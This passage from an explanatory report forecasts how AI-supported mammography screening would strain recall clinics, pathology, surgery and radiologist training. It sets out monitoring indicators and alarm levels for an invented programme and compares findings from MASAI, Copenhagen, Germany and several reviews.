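The map shows little strain on recall clinics and little added anxiety for women. The clinics can easily see three more women a week, and only about ten more women a year would go through a recall without having cancer. Two more consensus meetings a week are also manageable. Some women may even worry less, because faster reading could shorten the wait for results. In The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*, Liz O'Riordan, a retired breast surgeon who has had breast cancer, says women in parts of the UK wait two to three weeks for results and that the anxiety can be crippling. But nobody seems to have measured the effect on anxiety well. HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening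 med mammografi* (2024), a Swedish regional assessment, found no data on quality of life in any study it included.

**Biopsy and pathology.** The MASAI figures don't include biopsies, so the team uses rates from a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), in which 59.2% of biopsies found cancer without AI and 64.5% with it. At those rates, finding 500 cancers without AI takes about 840 biopsies and finding 640 with AI takes about 990, so the programme would do about 150 more a year. The laboratory spends an hour on each biopsy and two hours on the tissue from each operation, which brings it close to its limit.

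**Surgery.** Surgeons now operate on about 16 women a week, ten from screening and six who came to a doctor with symptoms. This split is realistic, since HTA syd says screening finds 60–65% of breast cancers among Swedish women of screening age. Another 2.8 operations a week would exceed the 18 slots. However, the trial's range for the rise in detection, 9% to 51%, means 0.9 to 5.1 extra operations a week. The total could therefore stay within capacity or exceed it by about three.

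The surge may also be temporary, since a cancer found this year can't be found again at the next screening. Of the 140 extra cancers, perhaps 20 would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers. The other 120 would have turned up at a later screening or not at all.

**Treatment of harmless cancers.** Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else before noticing them. Treating her brings only harm, but doctors can't tell which women these are. The concern is greatest for *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. In MASAI, screening detected 68 of these with AI and 45 without. Hernström and colleagues note that none of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main type, which is reassuring. However, the largest rise among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, from 67 without AI to 100 with it. The programme would treat about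 40 more in situ cancers and 60 more grade I invasive cancers a year, and some of those women would probably have been better off without the diagnosis.

**Radiologists' practice.** The programme's 25 readers average 8,300 readings a year, and it requires each of them to do at least 5,000 to maintain their skills. With AI, they would average 4,620. They would also see cancer very rarely in most of their work. Lång and colleagues found only six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so a radiologist could read 5,000 such mammograms for each cancer and would naturally start to trust the score.

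**Training of new readers.** MASAI let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* reports a similar arrangement in Copenhagen, where senior radiologists read the low-risk mammograms. A trainee can therefore learn only on examinations that two people read. The programme now has 100,000 of these a year, but with AI it would have about 7,900, including the few that the software fails to process. Five trainees who need 3,000 each would be 7,100 examinations short in total. They would also learn on an unrepresentative sample, because one in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening.

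### Which stress points to monitor

Before launch, the team can deal with the loss of practice that radiologists will face. It moves three of the 25 readers into the recall clinics, which leaves the other 22 with 5,250 readings each. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that doctors find less once they are used to AI, so each reader also reads 100 old mammograms without AI twice a year. Together, these extra readings take 88 of the 1,840 hours saved.

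The programme can also protect training by keeping two readers for 7,100 low-risk examinations a year and making one of them a trainee. This takes little extra senior time because an experienced radiologist reads these images anyway. But a busy department could easily let the arrangement lapse, so it needs monitoring.

Treatment of harmless cancers goes on the list because nobody can undo an unnecessary operation. Surgery has the highest ratio. The recall clinics are the fourth choice despite their low ratio, because a small change in the recall rate could overwhelm them. The laboratory already reports how long its results take, and the team asks for a copy.

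| Stress point | Indicators | Alarm level (invented) | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cancers | In situ share of cancers found; cancers found at each woman's next screening | In situ share above 25% over 12 months | The programme director has outside specialists review the recall decisions and treatment within a month |
| Surgery | Women waiting for an operation; share operated on within four weeks | 54 women waiting | The surgical director opens one extra session a week, paid for by the AI project |
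| Recall clinics | Recalls a week; days until the appointment | Average of 46 recalls a week over eight weeks | The clinic manager moves one radiologist session a week from reading to the clinic within five working days |
| Training | Shared examinations per trainee; score on old mammograms with known results | Any trainee below 600 examinations in a quarter | The head of training sends more low-risk examinations to two readers within a week |

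About 20% of the cancers found with AI in MASAI were in situ. With 640 cancers a year, chance alone would rarely push that share above 25%.

The alarm on the surgery waiting list has to go off early enough for staff to respond. The surgeons promise an operation within four weeks, and they can keep that promise as long as the list has no more than 72 women. An extra session takes ten weeks to staff. If the alarm goes off at 54 women, the list can grow by up to 1.8 women a week during those ten weeks without passing 72.

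It seems reasonable for the hospital to agree the money and staff for the session in advance, but to wait for the alarm before opening it. The forecast already exceeds capacity, which is a reason to open the session on launch day, but the forecast range includes the possibility of no overload, and an idle operating team is expensive.

### An invented first year

In week 18, the eight-week average reaches 48 recalls a week and sets off the recall alarm. The clinic manager moves one four-hour session from reading to the clinic, which adds five appointments a week, and an analyst starts looking for the cause.

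The analyst separates women who have attended before from those who haven't. Radiologists have no earlier images to compare for first-time attenders, so they recall a larger share of them. In the German study, the recall rate was about 95 per 1,000 for first-time attenders and 26 per 1,000 for the rest. The invented programme recalls 5% of first-time attenders and 1.8% of the rest. For the past two months, its mobile unit has been visiting a town that never had screening before, and the share of first-time attenders has risen from 9% to 19%. This increase alone raises recalls from 42 a week to 48.

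The recall rate within each group hasn't changed, the unit will leave soon, and the clinics can still see 50 women a week. This is a false alarm. The manager moves the session back after two weeks, having lost eight hours of reading. It would have been much worse to make the AI flag fewer mammograms, because that might have missed cancers. (MASAI's own staff watched the recall rate for a *fall*, for the same reason.)

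The surgery alarm is genuine. The waiting list was 30 at launch and has grown by an average of 0.8 women a week, so it reaches 54 in week 30. By then, screening has found 384 cancers, compared with the 300 expected at the old rate. About six women a week still come in with symptoms. If breast cancer were becoming more common in the region, that number should have risen too, so the AI is the likely cause of the increase. Managers have heard only good news until now because the headline metric has stayed at 28 since launch.

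The surgical director uses the agreed money to staff the extra session. The list reaches 62 by week 40, about three and a half weeks' work. The new session adds three operations a week, so the list then shrinks by 2.2 a week and is at 40 at the end of the year. No woman's operation is late because of the longer list, provided the surgeons take women roughly in order.

Most women come for screening every two years, so the first round of AI-supported readings will take two years. The programme should fund the session for that long, then check whether the number of cancers has fallen back.

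### If the recall rate is one percentage point higher

Now suppose that with AI the programme recalls 3.1% of women instead of 2.1%, and that none of the 1,000 additional women has cancer. If a quarter of these women need a biopsy, the same share as among all recalled women in the German study, the ratios change as follows.

| Receiving system | Ratio at 2.1% | Ratio at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall clinics | 0.3 | 2.1 |
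| Nurses who support recalled women | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Biopsy | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Pathology | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Surgery | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Radiologists' practice and training | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The clinics would become the worst part of the map, though they had looked like the safest. They would get 62 women a week for 50 appointments. After a year, 600 women would be waiting, and a newly recalled woman would wait 12 weeks to learn whether she had cancer. The number of women recalled who do not have cancer would rise from about 1,460 a year to 2,460.

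The headline metric would still be 28, because it counts only reading time. Vejborg (2026), who heads Copenhagen's programme, estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. If the metric also included clinic time, at 40 readings or 48 minutes per recalled woman, it would rise from 8.8 cancers per 100 hours without AI to 16.1 with AI at a recall rate of 2.1%, but only to 13.4 at 3.1%. The higher recall rate would also reduce the annual saving in radiologist time from 1,720 hours to 920.

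Even then, AI saves more radiologist time than the extra recalls use. The programme could staff the additional appointments with its own radiologists if it hadn't already cut their posts, though it would also need rooms, nurses and ultrasound machines. It shouldn't count on saving money, because HTA syd compared four scenarios, including differences in recalls and consensus meetings, and found that AI raised costs in the short term.

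A difference of one percentage point is quite possible. Vejborg describes a simulation on the records of 114,421 Danish women in which AI replaced the radiologists entirely and found as many cancers. The number of women without cancer who were recalled rose from 2,107 to 5,825, an increase of more than three percentage points as a share of all women screened. No programme in this section works that way, but the simulation shows how much the number of unnecessary recalls can depend on who makes the final decision.

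The rules for settling disagreements between readers also affect how much work AI creates. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of two readers with AI in a study of old mammograms from two English centres. At the first centre, where a further pair of readers settled only disagreements, their cases rose by 142%. At the second, where they reviewed every proposed recall, the rise was 22%. For 100,000 women, the first centre's increase would mean about 5,500 more cases a year, whereas an estimate based on MASAI's results would be only 110 more consensus meetings. Reading still took less time overall, but a map based on MASAI alone would have missed this extra work.

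### What real programmes have found

Copenhagen and the surrounding region have used AI since November 2021. Vejborg reports that the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. Fewer recalls relieve the clinics, but much of the fall may be a return to normal, because the rate had been 2.5% in the previous screening round. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Women screened after AI was introduced had mostly waited longer since their last screening, which gives cancers more time to grow, but detection also rose among women with similar waits.

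Lauritzen later compared 270,974 women screened before and after the change. Readings fell by 36%, and the share of cancers that screening missed fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These results agree well with MASAI's.

In the German study, which covered more than 460,000 women, radiologists chose case by case whether to use AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and found that screening with AI detected 17.6% more cancers, with slightly fewer recalls and about 8% more biopsies. The differences in recalls and biopsies could be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

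Both programmes give more reason than MASAI to worry about harmless cancers. In Germany, in situ cancers rose by 68%, while invasive cancers rose by only 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. In Copenhagen, the in situ share rose from 15% to 20%. Some in situ cancers would have become dangerous, so these figures don't prove overtreatment, but they support putting that indicator on the list.

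Reviews have not found a general increase in recalls. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies and found no overall change. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found a small fall that could be due to chance.

Ciurescu and colleagues found 22% more cancers in programmes that had introduced AI without randomisation, whereas Sossavi and colleagues found almost no increase. One likely reason is that the Sossavi review includes studies of old mammograms. In those studies, no doctor examined the women flagged only by the AI at the time, so any extra cancers may never have been found. Still, if detection doesn't rise in a programme, it would have no surge in surgery, and its main problems would be practice and training.

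The main results from these programmes cover readings, recalls and cancers, so they can't confirm the forecasts for surgeons or trainees. Norway is still recruiting for its own trial, and in December 2025 its public health institute listed how fast to introduce AI and what to monitor as open questions (FHI, 2025). NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that a trial of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites had begun.

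The English trial could test the rest of the map at little cost if each site recorded its waits for surgery and its trainees' readings before and after introducing AI. Training deserves particular attention because more than a fifth of the breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, as reported in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial*. AI may help the remaining radiologists cover the work, but new radiologists will still have to learn to read mammograms.
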